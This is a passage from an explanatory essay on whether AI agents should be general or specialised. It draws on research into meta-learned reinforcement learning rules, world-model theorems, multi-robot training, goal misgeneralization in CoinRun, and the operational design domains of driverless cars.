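$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the average is over environments $e$ and tasks $g$, as well as over chance events. The agent is told its task but has to work out what it can about the environment from experience. Zhu points out that the real world may offer neither cheap trials nor an accurate simulator, and suggests also learning from videos, robot recordings and text. The engineers still have to decide how much each source counts, and in doing so they choose the distribution behind the average.

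### One learning rule from 57 games and another from 103

AdA applies what it has learned about learning without changing its weights. Meta-learning can also produce a rule for updating weights, which engineers can use to train new agents from scratch. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an early paper on this approach, described a way to learn the entire update rule, including what the agent should try to predict.

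DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, took this much further. A separate "meta-network" takes in a short stretch of an agent's experience, including its rewards and its own predictions, and outputs targets. The agent's network then changes its policy and predictions to move closer to these targets, which are random at first. Many agents play different games under the same meta-network, and the researchers keep adjusting it so that the agents earn more reward. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, but after training they carried information about coming events such as large rewards.

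The researchers ran this process twice. The rule called Disco57 came from 57 Atari games. Disco103 came from the same games plus the 16 Procgen games and 30 tasks in DMLab, a 3D world. They then tested both on three games that neither rule had met. In Crafter the player gathers resources and survives, in NetHack it explores a dungeon, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes into place. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, gives these results:

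| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments used to find the rule | 57 | 103 |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| Computing | 1,024 chip cores for 64 hours | 2,048 chip cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | better than earlier hand-designed rules | similar to Disco57 |
| Crafter | competitive | human level |
| NetHack | third place on a 2021 contest's leaderboard | better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban | worse than Disco103 | close to the best known result |

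Disco103 also did better on Procgen and DMLab, but its training included those games, so the gains aren't evidence of broader generalisation. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are a fairer test, and Disco103 did better on all three without losing much on Atari.

These results support training on a wider range of tasks, but Disco103 also used more computing than Disco57, about 123,000 core-hours compared with 66,000, and its extra environments were more challenging. A run on the original 57 games with 123,000 core-hours would show how much of the improvement came from computing alone.

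Although NetHack was new to the rule, the agent that the rule trained got plenty of practice at the game. This makes the test much easier than AdA's, in which the agent had only a few minutes and no further training. Nearly all the strong evidence also comes from games with a fixed list of possible moves, so it's unclear how well either rule would train a robot with continuously moving joints.

The form of a learning rule may help it transfer. A network with memory can memorise that the first action is best, but Kirsch and colleagues argue that rules which act through standard weight updates can't, because they treat all inputs and actions alike unless someone builds in a difference. But direct comparisons are rare. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a "severe lack of comparison" between ways of meta-learning such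 algorithms.

### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals in a single environment must have learned how that environment works.

In this setting, a goal is a list of conditions to meet in order, such as reaching the door, pushing it and finding it open. Its depth is the number of conditions. A composite goal lets the agent choose between several lists. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every composite goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

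Let $P$ be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. The theorem states that anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when goals are 101 steps deep and 0.024 when they are 1,001 steps deep. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals the probability to within about 0.07 at depth 1,001. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. If $P$ is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than $P$, so the agent might not know that the event can happen at all.

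The proof gives the agent a choice that reveals what it expects. Suppose a stuck door opens on 30% of pushes, and a robot has to push it 100 times. The robot succeeds if it beeps first and the door then opens at most 29 times, or if it flashes its light first and the door then opens more than 29 times. Flashing is the better choice, with a 54% chance of success against 46%. If the threshold is 30 instead of 29, beeping is better, with 55% against 45%.

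An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the less likely option only if its chance is at least 90% of the other's. The chances are not that close in either case, so the robot must flash at 29 and beep at 30. An observer who has never seen the door can conclude that it opens about 30% of the time.

This argument doesn't apply to agents with only immediate goals. If the goal has to be met straight after the first action, there's no time for a beep or a flash beforehand, and the agent's choice can only show how one action compares with another. Suppose pushing and pulling are equally likely to open the door. An agent that wants it open now does equally well with either, whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer that chance from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent chooses perfectly for every immediate goal, its choices may not let us put any limit on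 the probabilities.

In a house with 100 states and four actions, a specialist robot with one fixed goal can store its best action for each state in 200 bits. A generalist robot that handles every deep goal well has to encode all 40,000 of the house's transition probabilities to some accuracy. These probabilities are enough to work out a good policy for any other goal in the house. The theorem shows that the generalist's policy contains this information, but not that the robot can use it to plan.

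Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The average error still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth the agents could handle, which suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the transition probabilities in simple environments.

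### Many goals in a restricted world

The theorem is about general agents, but it makes strong assumptions about the environment. There must be finitely many states, the rules can't change over time, and the agent must see the full state. Every state must also be reachable from every other. These conditions exclude the hallway with a shaft behind one door. The proof relies on the robot being able to return to the stuck door and push it again, but an agent can test the shaft only once.

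The first version of the theorem also assumed that the agent never makes random choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to randomised agents and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For randomised agents in fully visible environments, the result requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between beeping and flashing fails at such goals half the time whatever the door does, so it can reach that rate without knowing anything about the door.

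Randomness also makes the guarantee weaker. In the earlier example, with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.032 at depth 1,001. Another result in the paper reduces the number of goals that the agent has to handle. It still grows exponentially with depth, but the original theorem, as stated, covers a number of goals that grows doubly exponentially. (The original proof needs only a small subset of them.)

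An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment may still fail in another. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their surroundings, and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Suppose the hall light and an air filter always come on together. To achieve any goal in that house, the robot only needs to know which of its actions turns them both on. If an electrician then removes the light, the robot needs to know whether the filter gets its power through the light, which it could not have learned from any amount of practice with the old wiring.

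## One agent for many tasks or one agent for each

If an agent has limited memory, computing power and training time, taking on more tasks leaves less for each one. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from this that designers should build specialists, such as one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry.

### The adaptable specialist

Goldfeder and colleagues draw on biology and economics as well as machine learning. A generalist organism has traits suited to many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. In economics, competition removes firms that don't meet their market's requirements. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the same pressure to remove AI systems that are too costly or too inaccurate in the domains that matter.

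They propose a goal called "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system meets this goal if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new task. They think a checklist of skills wouldn't work because the list of possible skills never ends. They don't define "useful".

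This goal requires more breadth than the slogan suggests. A system that can quickly learn either protein folding or laundry must start with knowledge that helps with both, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that specialising in a wide range of tasks takes generic knowledge. They suggest getting it from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting hidden parts of that data. They reject a single system meant to perform every task without further adaptation.

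Learning speed also depends on what the learner already knows. A robot that has cleaned a thousand kitchens may learn to clean the next one in minutes, but that is little evidence of how fast it would learn to fold shirts. Anyone who measures learning speed has to choose which new tasks to time, which again means choosing a class of tasks.

### The best program for a given machine

A definition from 1995 makes the resource argument more precise. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the fact that an agent's policy has to run as a program on some machine. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, E)$ be the average score of program $l$ on that machine in environments of class $E$. The bounded-optimal program is

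$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E).$$

AIXI, by contrast, maximises its expected reward with no limit on computing. A bounded-optimal robot may follow a crude rule because the dust would have moved by the time it worked out a better action. The best program depends on both $M$ and $E$, so a faster processor or a wider class of environments can change which program is best.

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters and has limited time to read each address. If its designers know the deadline, they can pick a reading method that just fits it. Otherwise, they can have the machine run methods that take 1, 2, 4, 8 milliseconds and so on, one after another, and use the result of the last one to finish. Whenever the deadline comes, that method will have had more than a quarter of the available time. On a processor four times as fast, this machine therefore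 does as well as one designed for the exact deadline. The fourfold increase in speed needed to cover every possible deadline is far smaller than we might expect from the resource argument.

Suppose a company wants to clean kitchens and bathrooms. Two robots, each with its own computer and the best program for its own room, will do at least as well as any single program on one such computer, but they use twice the hardware. If the company has only one computer, it could give each room's program half the memory and add a short rule for recognising which room the robot is in. This combination is itself a single program, so the bounded-optimal program for both rooms does at least as well.

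Whether one agent can handle several tasks with limited capacity depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose the programs for two rooms need 600 megabytes each and the computer has 1,000. If 400 megabytes of each program is the same code for steering and avoiding obstacles, the two fit together in 800. If they have only 100 in common, they need 1,100, and the designers must leave something out. The resource argument relies on the assumption that real tasks are more like the second case, competing for capacity more than they share it. Goldfeder and colleagues don't estimate how common each case is.

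### When pooling data lowers the error

Agents also have to learn from limited data, and data from one task can help an agent learn another even when memory is plentiful. Suppose a robot needs to estimate how long the kitchen and the hall each take to clean, to plan its battery use. The true averages differ by $\delta$ minutes. Individual cleaning times vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 6 minutes, and the robot has timed each room $n = 9$ times.

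If it averages each room's times separately, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n = 4$. If it averages all 18 times and uses the result for both rooms, the error due to chance is halved, but the estimate is now off by half the difference between the rooms:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n} + \frac{\delta^2}{4}.$$

This is 3 for rooms that differ by 2 minutes, so pooling helps, and 6 for rooms that differ by 4 minutes, so pooling hurts. Pooling breaks even when $\delta^2 = 2\sigma^2/n$, a difference of about 2.8 minutes.

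With more data, separate averages can become more accurate than a pooled average for the same two rooms. If the rooms differ by 2 minutes and each is timed 36 times, the separate averages have an error of 1 and the pooled average has an error of 1.5. An experiment in which pooling small data sets helps therefore doesn't show that pooling large ones would help.

The robot can also share partially, by giving the hall's average a weight $w$ when it estimates the kitchen's time. The best weight is

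$$w = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{2\sigma^2/n + \delta^2}.$$

With nine timings and a difference of 4 minutes, $w$ is 1/6 and the error is about 3.3, lower than with separate averages or full pooling. In this example, the right amount of sharing always gives a lower error than no sharing, but the robot needs a rough idea of $\delta$ to find that amount.

### Conflicting gradients and routing

A neural network shares most of its parameters among its tasks. Each task has a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that task's error fastest. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction. In joint training, each step goes opposite the sum of the tasks' gradients.

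Suppose a network has two parameters and is trained on two tasks, whose gradients are $(4, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. A small step of size $\eta$ against their sum, $(2, 2)$, lowers the first task's error by about $10\eta$ but raises the second's by about $2\eta$. The gradients conflict, meaning their dot product is negative (here $-7$). If such steps leave the network worse at the second task than it would have been without training on the first, the result is called negative transfer.

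In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy called gradient surgery, which removes from each gradient the part that directly opposes the other. In this example, the adjusted step improves both tasks, by about $7.2\eta$ and $2.1\eta$. Tasks that conflict at one moment in training may still be compatible, since a larger network may have parameter settings that suit both.

Conflict between tasks is harder to avoid if the network can't tell them apart. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that two robots with different bodies can receive similar images but need different joint movements. A network trained only on the images may learn an average movement that suits neither robot. It can do better if its input also identifies the robot it is controlling.

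Routing keeps tasks apart inside the network. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small router scores several expert submodules for each input and sends the input to the highest scorer or the top few. The network doesn't run or update the other experts on that input, so training on bathrooms need not change an expert that handles kitchens. With eight experts of 100 million parameters each and a router that picks one, each input uses 100 million of those parameters, but the machine still has to store all 800 million.

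Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of these networks as an acknowledgement that a general system works best when its parts specialise. They may be right, but the networks also let designers get some of the benefits of specialists without building separate agents. *Being-H0.5* (BeingBeyond Team, 2026) describes one such model, which controls several kinds of robot and is, in Russell and Subramanian's terms, one program on one machine. Some of its experts hold knowledge about movement that all the robots use, while others specialise, and the model routes each input according to the robot's body.

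### One controller for twelve humanoids

A controller that keeps a humanoid robot walking has to suit the robot's weight, proportions and motors, so engineers usually train a new one for each model. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one controller for all of them. They randomly varied the masses, proportions and joints of a template humanoid while keeping every body physically possible. The resulting bodies had 12 to 32 working joints. They then tested the controller in simulation on twelve existing humanoids that it hadn't trained on, and compared it with twelve specialists, each trained on its own robot.

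The shared controller earned about 85% of the specialists' reward. Like the specialists, it kept all twelve robots upright, but it followed some commands less precisely. Its average error in forward speed was 0.084 metres per second, against 0.060 for the specialists. It held the pelvis closer to the requested angle than they did. The comparison favoured the specialists, since they had trained on the robots used in the test.

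Next, Xue and colleagues trained copies of the shared controller further, one on each robot. These fine-tuned controllers earned about 10% more reward than the specialists and learned faster than controllers that started from scratch. That comparison of training time leaves out the shared training, which engineers have to do only once. Two earlier methods for sharing a controller, trained on the same random bodies, matched the specialists after fine-tuning but didn't beat them, so breadth alone doesn't explain the gain.

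In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) found that policies shared across robots did much better than specialists on one robot and clearly worse on others. The experiment used seven simulated humanoids, between 48 and 81 centimetres tall, that had to get up after a fall. Spraggett trained specialists for each robot and shared policies on six robots at a time, all with the same settings, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. On NUGUS, the tallest robot, the best shared policy beat the specialists by 61 percentage points. It did worse by 20 points on Wolfgang, 18 on Bez2, and less than 15 on each of the other four.

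NUGUS's specialists failed to learn the task, perhaps because the common settings didn't suit that robot, so tuning those settings might have reduced the shared policy's advantage. The losses may also overstate the conflict between robots, because each policy trained for 600,000 steps, which gives a shared policy only about 100,000 per robot if the six had equal shares.

Spraggett also varied which robots were used in training. Policies trained without the Wolfgang robot got it to stand up 37% of the time after training on one other robot and 86% after training on four. With six, the rate slipped, and Spraggett suggests that outliers such as NUGUS had introduced competing ways of getting up and used up training time. Training on three robots chosen for their extreme differences gave a success rate of 16% or less. As with the two rooms, adding a source of data helps only if it is similar enough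 to the task.

### Five sources of data in one model

Zhang, Luo and colleagues pooled data from machines that differ much more. The data came from a single-armed robot with 13 joints, two humanoid robots with 26 and 31 joints, and two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO for handling objects and RoboCasa for kitchen tasks. They fine-tuned separate copies of the Being-H0.5 model to imitate the recorded actions, either from one source or from all five. They then tested the physical robots on twelve tasks, such as pouring water and wiping a whiteboard, with 20 attempts at each.

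The specialists succeeded in 60.8% of attempts and the pooled model in 50.0%. The pooled model did worse on all twelve tasks, by 10 or 15 percentage points on each, so a chance result on one task can't explain the gap.

Conflict between the robots could explain this result, but so could the pooled model having fewer training steps for each source. Every model trained for 60,000 steps, so the pooled one had only about 12,000 per source if the five sources had equal shares. In *Being-H0.5*, the BeingBeyond team had earlier run a similar comparison on only the two simulated benchmarks, and gave the pooled model twice as many steps as each specialist because it had two sources to learn from. The table shows the five-source results from Zhang and colleagues beside the two-source results from *Being-H0.5*.

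| Test | Sources pooled | Steps for the pooled model | Specialists | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve physical tasks | five | same as one specialist | 60.8% | 50.0% |
| LIBERO | five | same as one specialist | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| LIBERO | two | twice one specialist | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| RoboCasa | five | same as one specialist | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| RoboCasa | two | twice one specialist | 53.9% | 53.3% |

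The loss shrank from 3.4 points to 0.6 on RoboCasa and from 2.1 to 1.3 on LIBERO. This suggests that dilution accounts for part of the loss, though the two-source model was also trained on fewer kinds of robot. Researchers would have to train the five-source model for 300,000 steps to separate the two effects.

The training method matters too. Zhang and colleagues developed one that gives more weight to recorded actions with clear effects. A scoring network tries to pick out what followed an action from a set of mostly unrelated outcomes. If it succeeds easily, the action had a clear effect, and the example can count for up to four times as much as normal. Examples with unclear effects can count for as little as a quarter. With this method the specialists reached 67.1% and the pooled model 63.8%, a gap of eight attempts out of 240, which could easily be chance.

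The BeingBeyond team also found that a generalist depends heavily on broad earlier training. Before fine-tuning, their model had learned from more than 35,000 hours of human video, robot recordings and general material combining images and text. On physical robots, this generalist came close to the specialists in most groups of tasks. Without the earlier training, the specialists could still learn from the robot recordings, but the generalist became much worse. With it, the generalist also had some success at tasks the team had never recorded on the robot being tested, where a specialist trained only on that robot's recordings would have had no examples to learn from.

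### Practising with one object or many

Comparisons can also mislead when one side has better information. Lee, Heo and Yang (2026), in *UniDex-ViTac*, trained a simulated robot hand to grasp and lift ten household objects. Ten specialists, one per object, succeeded 94.3% of the time, and a single generalist succeeded 68.3%. But the specialists knew each object's exact position, mass and friction, and had a recorded human movement to follow. The generalist had only what a physical robot could sense: a depth camera's view, the position of its own joints and fingertips, and a yes-or-no touch signal from each of four fingertips. The 26-point gap therefore reflects the generalist's poorer information as well as its wider range of objects.

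A different run by Lee and colleagues is a better test of breadth. One network learned to lift all ten objects by trial and error, with the same information, rewards and network size as a specialist. It had 10,000 training updates, as many as the ten specialists together, and finished at 56.0%, 38 points below them. Neither missing information nor less practice explains this gap, so either learning to lift some objects interfered with learning to lift others, or the network was too small for all ten. The 56.0% comes from the end of a single training run and the specialists' score from a separate evaluation, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

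The generalist that reached 68.3% learned by copying 10,000 successful attempts by the specialists. It did better than the jointly trained network even though it had poorer information. So when joint practice fails, engineers may still be able to build a generalist by training specialists first and then combining what they learned. On a physical robot, this generalist also lifted five objects that were new to it, in 31 of 50 attempts.

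Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) got much better results from training one model on many tasks together in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They started with π0.5, a general robot model that already succeeded about 30% of the time at their simulated tasks. Each task was to pick up a certain object in a certain room. They trained some copies of the model on one task and others on up to 144.

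On the tasks used in training, the single-task experts did slightly better than the models trained on many tasks. But with one of the training methods, a single run on 16 tasks performed about as well as 16 separate runs, using the same amount of collected experience and 2.9 times fewer gradient steps.

Models that practised many tasks did much better than models that practised only one when both were tested on tasks new to them. Practising one task usually made the robot worse than the original π0.5 at picking up unfamiliar objects. Practising many raised its success rate by up to 39 percentage points on unfamiliar objects, and by up to 58 on familiar objects in new rooms. These gains came from methods that train a second network, called a critic, to predict how well each possible action will turn out. Training the robot to copy successful attempts helped much less.

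The kind of variety also mattered. Practice in sixteen rooms with the same object hardly helped the robot with new objects, while practice with eight objects, each in one room, helped it with both new objects and new rooms. Korniak and colleagues repeated the study on LIBERO, whose tasks have less in common. One of the critic-based methods barely improved on the original model there after joint practice on 64 tasks, and none of the models got better at new tasks. All these results come from simulation, but they fit the estimation example well.

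### Language agents that don't know the domain in advance

A company can also make a language-model agent narrower without retraining it, by giving it only the tools for one kind of work. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this restriction in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, combines seven existing tests of search, programming, reasoning and tool use. In the narrow setting, each agent had only the tools for the test it was taking. In the general setting, it had the tools for all seven and had to work out which ones it needed.

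Most of the ten models lost between 10% and 30% of their average score in the general setting. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9 to 47.1, a loss of 22.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the reasoning test fell from 61.3 to 24.0. Because each model took the same tests in both settings, differences in training or size can't explain the losses. All ten models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

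The extra tools sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a difficult search test rose from 16.2 to 23.1. Li and colleagues traced such gains to agents using tools from other domains. In one case, an agent that needed details about a language model queried an online catalogue of models instead of searching the web. A designer who had fixed the domain in advance would have removed that tool.

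Routing requests between sets of tools, rather than between parts of a network, might recover much of the loss. A small program could predict the domain of each request and give the agent only the matching tools. If the program were right 90% of the time and GPT-5 failed on every misclassified request, the average score would still be about 55, provided the correctly classified requests were as hard as the rest.

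Specialist models can lose their lead as general ones improve. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave general agents access to several specialist scientific models, including AstroSage-8B, a language model trained for astronomy. On 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, AstroSage did worse than the general Qwen3.5 models that ran the agents, so an agent was better off ignoring it. The Qwen3.5 models are newer and much larger, with 35 to 397 billion parameters to AstroSage's 8 billion. The result therefore doesn't show that training on astronomy was a mistake, and a Qwen3.5 model with the same extra training might do better still.

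The specialists were still ahead on the other three tasks, which were estimating from images how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, finding the regions of DNA where cells start reading genes, and predicting how RNA molecules fold. AstroSage answers questions in text, as general language models are trained to do. The other specialists work with galaxy images and genetic sequences, so the general models had less relevant training. These tasks are closer to Goldfeder and colleagues' example of protein folding.

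A general agent doesn't have to match a specialist that it can run. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, the agent had to find the right scientific model, write the code to run it and prepare the data. Over more than 18,000 runs, the agent's score depended most on the information it received, which ranged from the task alone to a full recipe for using the specialist. A larger general model or more time had less effect. The scores were also unreliable, since about 54% of their variation came from repeating the same set-up. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves suggest combining specialists into larger systems, with engineers designing how they coordinate. A general agent could do some of that coordinating, but for now it seems to need good instructions.

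### Broad training first, specialisation later

Many of the specialists in these comparisons began as generalists. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs from Being-H0.5, which had trained on 30 kinds of robot, and Korniak and colleagues' single-task experts all started as π0.5. NVIDIA's system for the programming olympiad was a general language model before its specialised training. These studies compare ways to finish training a broad model, so they provide little evidence about agents that were narrow from the start.

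Xue and colleagues did train specialists from scratch, and their result is the hardest to reconcile with the resource argument. The specialists beat the shared controller, as expected from that argument. But the fine-tuned controllers beat specialists trained only on the right body, even though much of their own training had been on other bodies. In that case, experience with other robots helped more than it hurt. Partial pooling of the two rooms' cleaning times follows the same logic, because the estimate for the kitchen improves when it is based mostly on the kitchen's own data and slightly on the hall's.

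Engineers can also use one method to build a separate agent for each task. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes generalisable frameworks from generalisable agents. A generalisable framework produces a good agent for any domain once developers add data from that domain, while a generalisable agent does well in domains its fine-tuning didn't cover. DiscoRL's learning rules are closer to a generalisable framework, since they train a new agent for each game. A framework that produces only specialists could meet Goldfeder and colleagues' goal of fast adaptation.

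A broad model may lose some of its abilities when a company specialises it. After practising 144 tasks that included no wine bottles, one version of Korniak and colleagues' robot picked up wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the original π0.5 model. Another version kept π0.5 unchanged, used a critic to choose among its suggested actions, and succeeded 44% of the time. The first version was better at the tasks it had practised, but a company that uses it has good reason to keep a copy of the original model in case it needs to handle bottles later.

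## When the environment falls outside the assumed class

The guarantees for restricted classes hold only if the true environment belongs to the class. If it doesn't, the agent's model is misspecified. Engineers can rarely describe the world exactly, so it matters how much performance an agent loses when its assumption is slightly wrong.

### An assumption that is almost true

If an agent turns left or right at each of 20 successive forks, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, one of which has a reward of 1. The designers describe each leaf by $d$ features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. If this is exactly true, the agent can try $d$ leaves whose feature vectors are linearly independent, solve for the weights and calculate where the reward is.

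Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that this shortcut can disappear when the assumption is only approximately true. They give every leaf a random feature vector of unit length. In many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two different leaves' vectors is close to zero. If the weights equal the rewarding leaf's features, the weighted sum is 1 at that leaf and close to 0 at every other, so the linear model is nearly right everywhere. But the agent doesn't know the weights, and finding no reward at one leaf rules out only that leaf.

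*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that about $8\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ features are enough for a linear approximation of the reward to have an error below $\varepsilon$ at all $k$ leaves. For a million leaves and an error of 0.2, that is about 2,800 features. If the reward were exactly linear in these features, the agent would need at most about that many attempts. With an error of up to 0.2, it needs about 524,000 on average, as many as with no features.

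The agent in Du and colleagues' proof already knows where every action leads, but that knowledge doesn't help. They also prove that learning can take exponentially many attempts even if a linear rule picks the best action in every state by a clear margin. An agent that can watch an expert follow such a rule needs far fewer attempts.

Lattimore and colleagues found that learning can still be efficient if the agent accepts a worse result. For any set of $d$ features, about $4d\ln\ln d + 16$ attempts are enough to find an action whose reward is within

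$$2\varepsilon\left(1+\sqrt{2d}\right)$$

of the best. With 400 features and an error of 0.001, the agent needs about 2,900 attempts to get within 0.06 of the best action, however many actions there are. Getting within just over 0.001 can take about $10^{21}$. The result doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, because in the tree with 2,800 features the formula gives about 30, and no reward there is larger than 1.

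The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ doesn't appear in ordinary prediction, because a predictor only has to be accurate on average over cases like those it has seen. But an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, which may be one of the few whose value the model badly overestimates.

*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) objects that the hard tree example uses uninformative features. Du and colleagues consider the example more typical, since almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. But engineers usually choose features that make similar actions look similar, rather than random ones, so the tree is probably a poor guide to how often a small error does this much damage.

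An agent that relies on a false assumption also keeps losing reward. Lattimore and colleagues prove a regret bound for repeated choices in which one term grows in proportion to the number of steps. When the assumption is true, regret can grow with only the square root of that number. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) has a similar term and explains that it is generally unavoidable. If the best policy the agent can find within its class loses 0.06 points per step, the agent loses 60,000 points in a million steps. The loss can be larger when actions have delayed effects. For an agent with discount factor $\gamma$, Lattimore and colleagues' bound contains a further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9.

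Where the model is wrong also matters. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) assumes that the model's error under any policy is at most a certain fraction of the reward that policy loses compared with the best one, so the model must be accurate for good policies but can be badly wrong for poor ones. Regret then again grows only with the square root of time. For example, a cleaning robot with a completely false model of the garage may lose little if cleaning the garage is a poor choice anyway.

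### Agents that ran past the coin

Training tasks can also build a false assumption into an agent, even if nobody wrote it down. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

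*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels, far more than Procgen agents usually need to cope with new levels of the same kind. In the training levels, an agent that sought the coin would have earned the same reward as one that sought the right end. More levels of this kind couldn't separate the two goals, so the result depended on the agent's inductive bias. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

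Di Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their agents were still good at crossing the level but used that skill to pursue the wrong goal. A test that measured only how well the agents avoided obstacles would have missed the problem.

A small amount of the right variety in training can prevent this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when training spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to get coins anywhere. But designers have to realise in advance that the coin's position matters. The 2023 paper describes another approach, in which the agent kept learning in the altered levels without rewards. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

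### Where a car may drive itself

Makers of driverless cars state many of their assumptions as an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they have designed a car to drive itself. The domain restricts the car's self-driving to those conditions, even if its software could attempt to drive in others.

Regulators set some of the limits. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that specifies where its cars may drive. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November 2025 the department extended the permitted area to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo also sets its own limits and widens them in stages. In a new city, it first offers driverless rides to its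 employees and later opens the service to the public.

A company can also narrow the domain quickly when it finds a problem. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of such floods. This reduced the risk while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, which it was still developing when it filed the report in May.

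A car also has to be able to leave its domain safely. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) and braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs 150 metres to stop, so it has to recognise a closed road well before reaching it. Stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, so the car may need to reach an exit or the roadside.

International rules now cover some of this. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems in June 2026. It requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of a companion proposal, describes testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release. Under an amendment proposed in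 June 2026, manufacturers would explain how a system responds to failures, for instance by switching to a backup or turning off some automated functions.

### What a declared domain lets engineers measure

A crash rate is meaningful only for a particular mix of roads and conditions, and a declared domain lets engineers choose a relevant mix. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo also calculates a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths.

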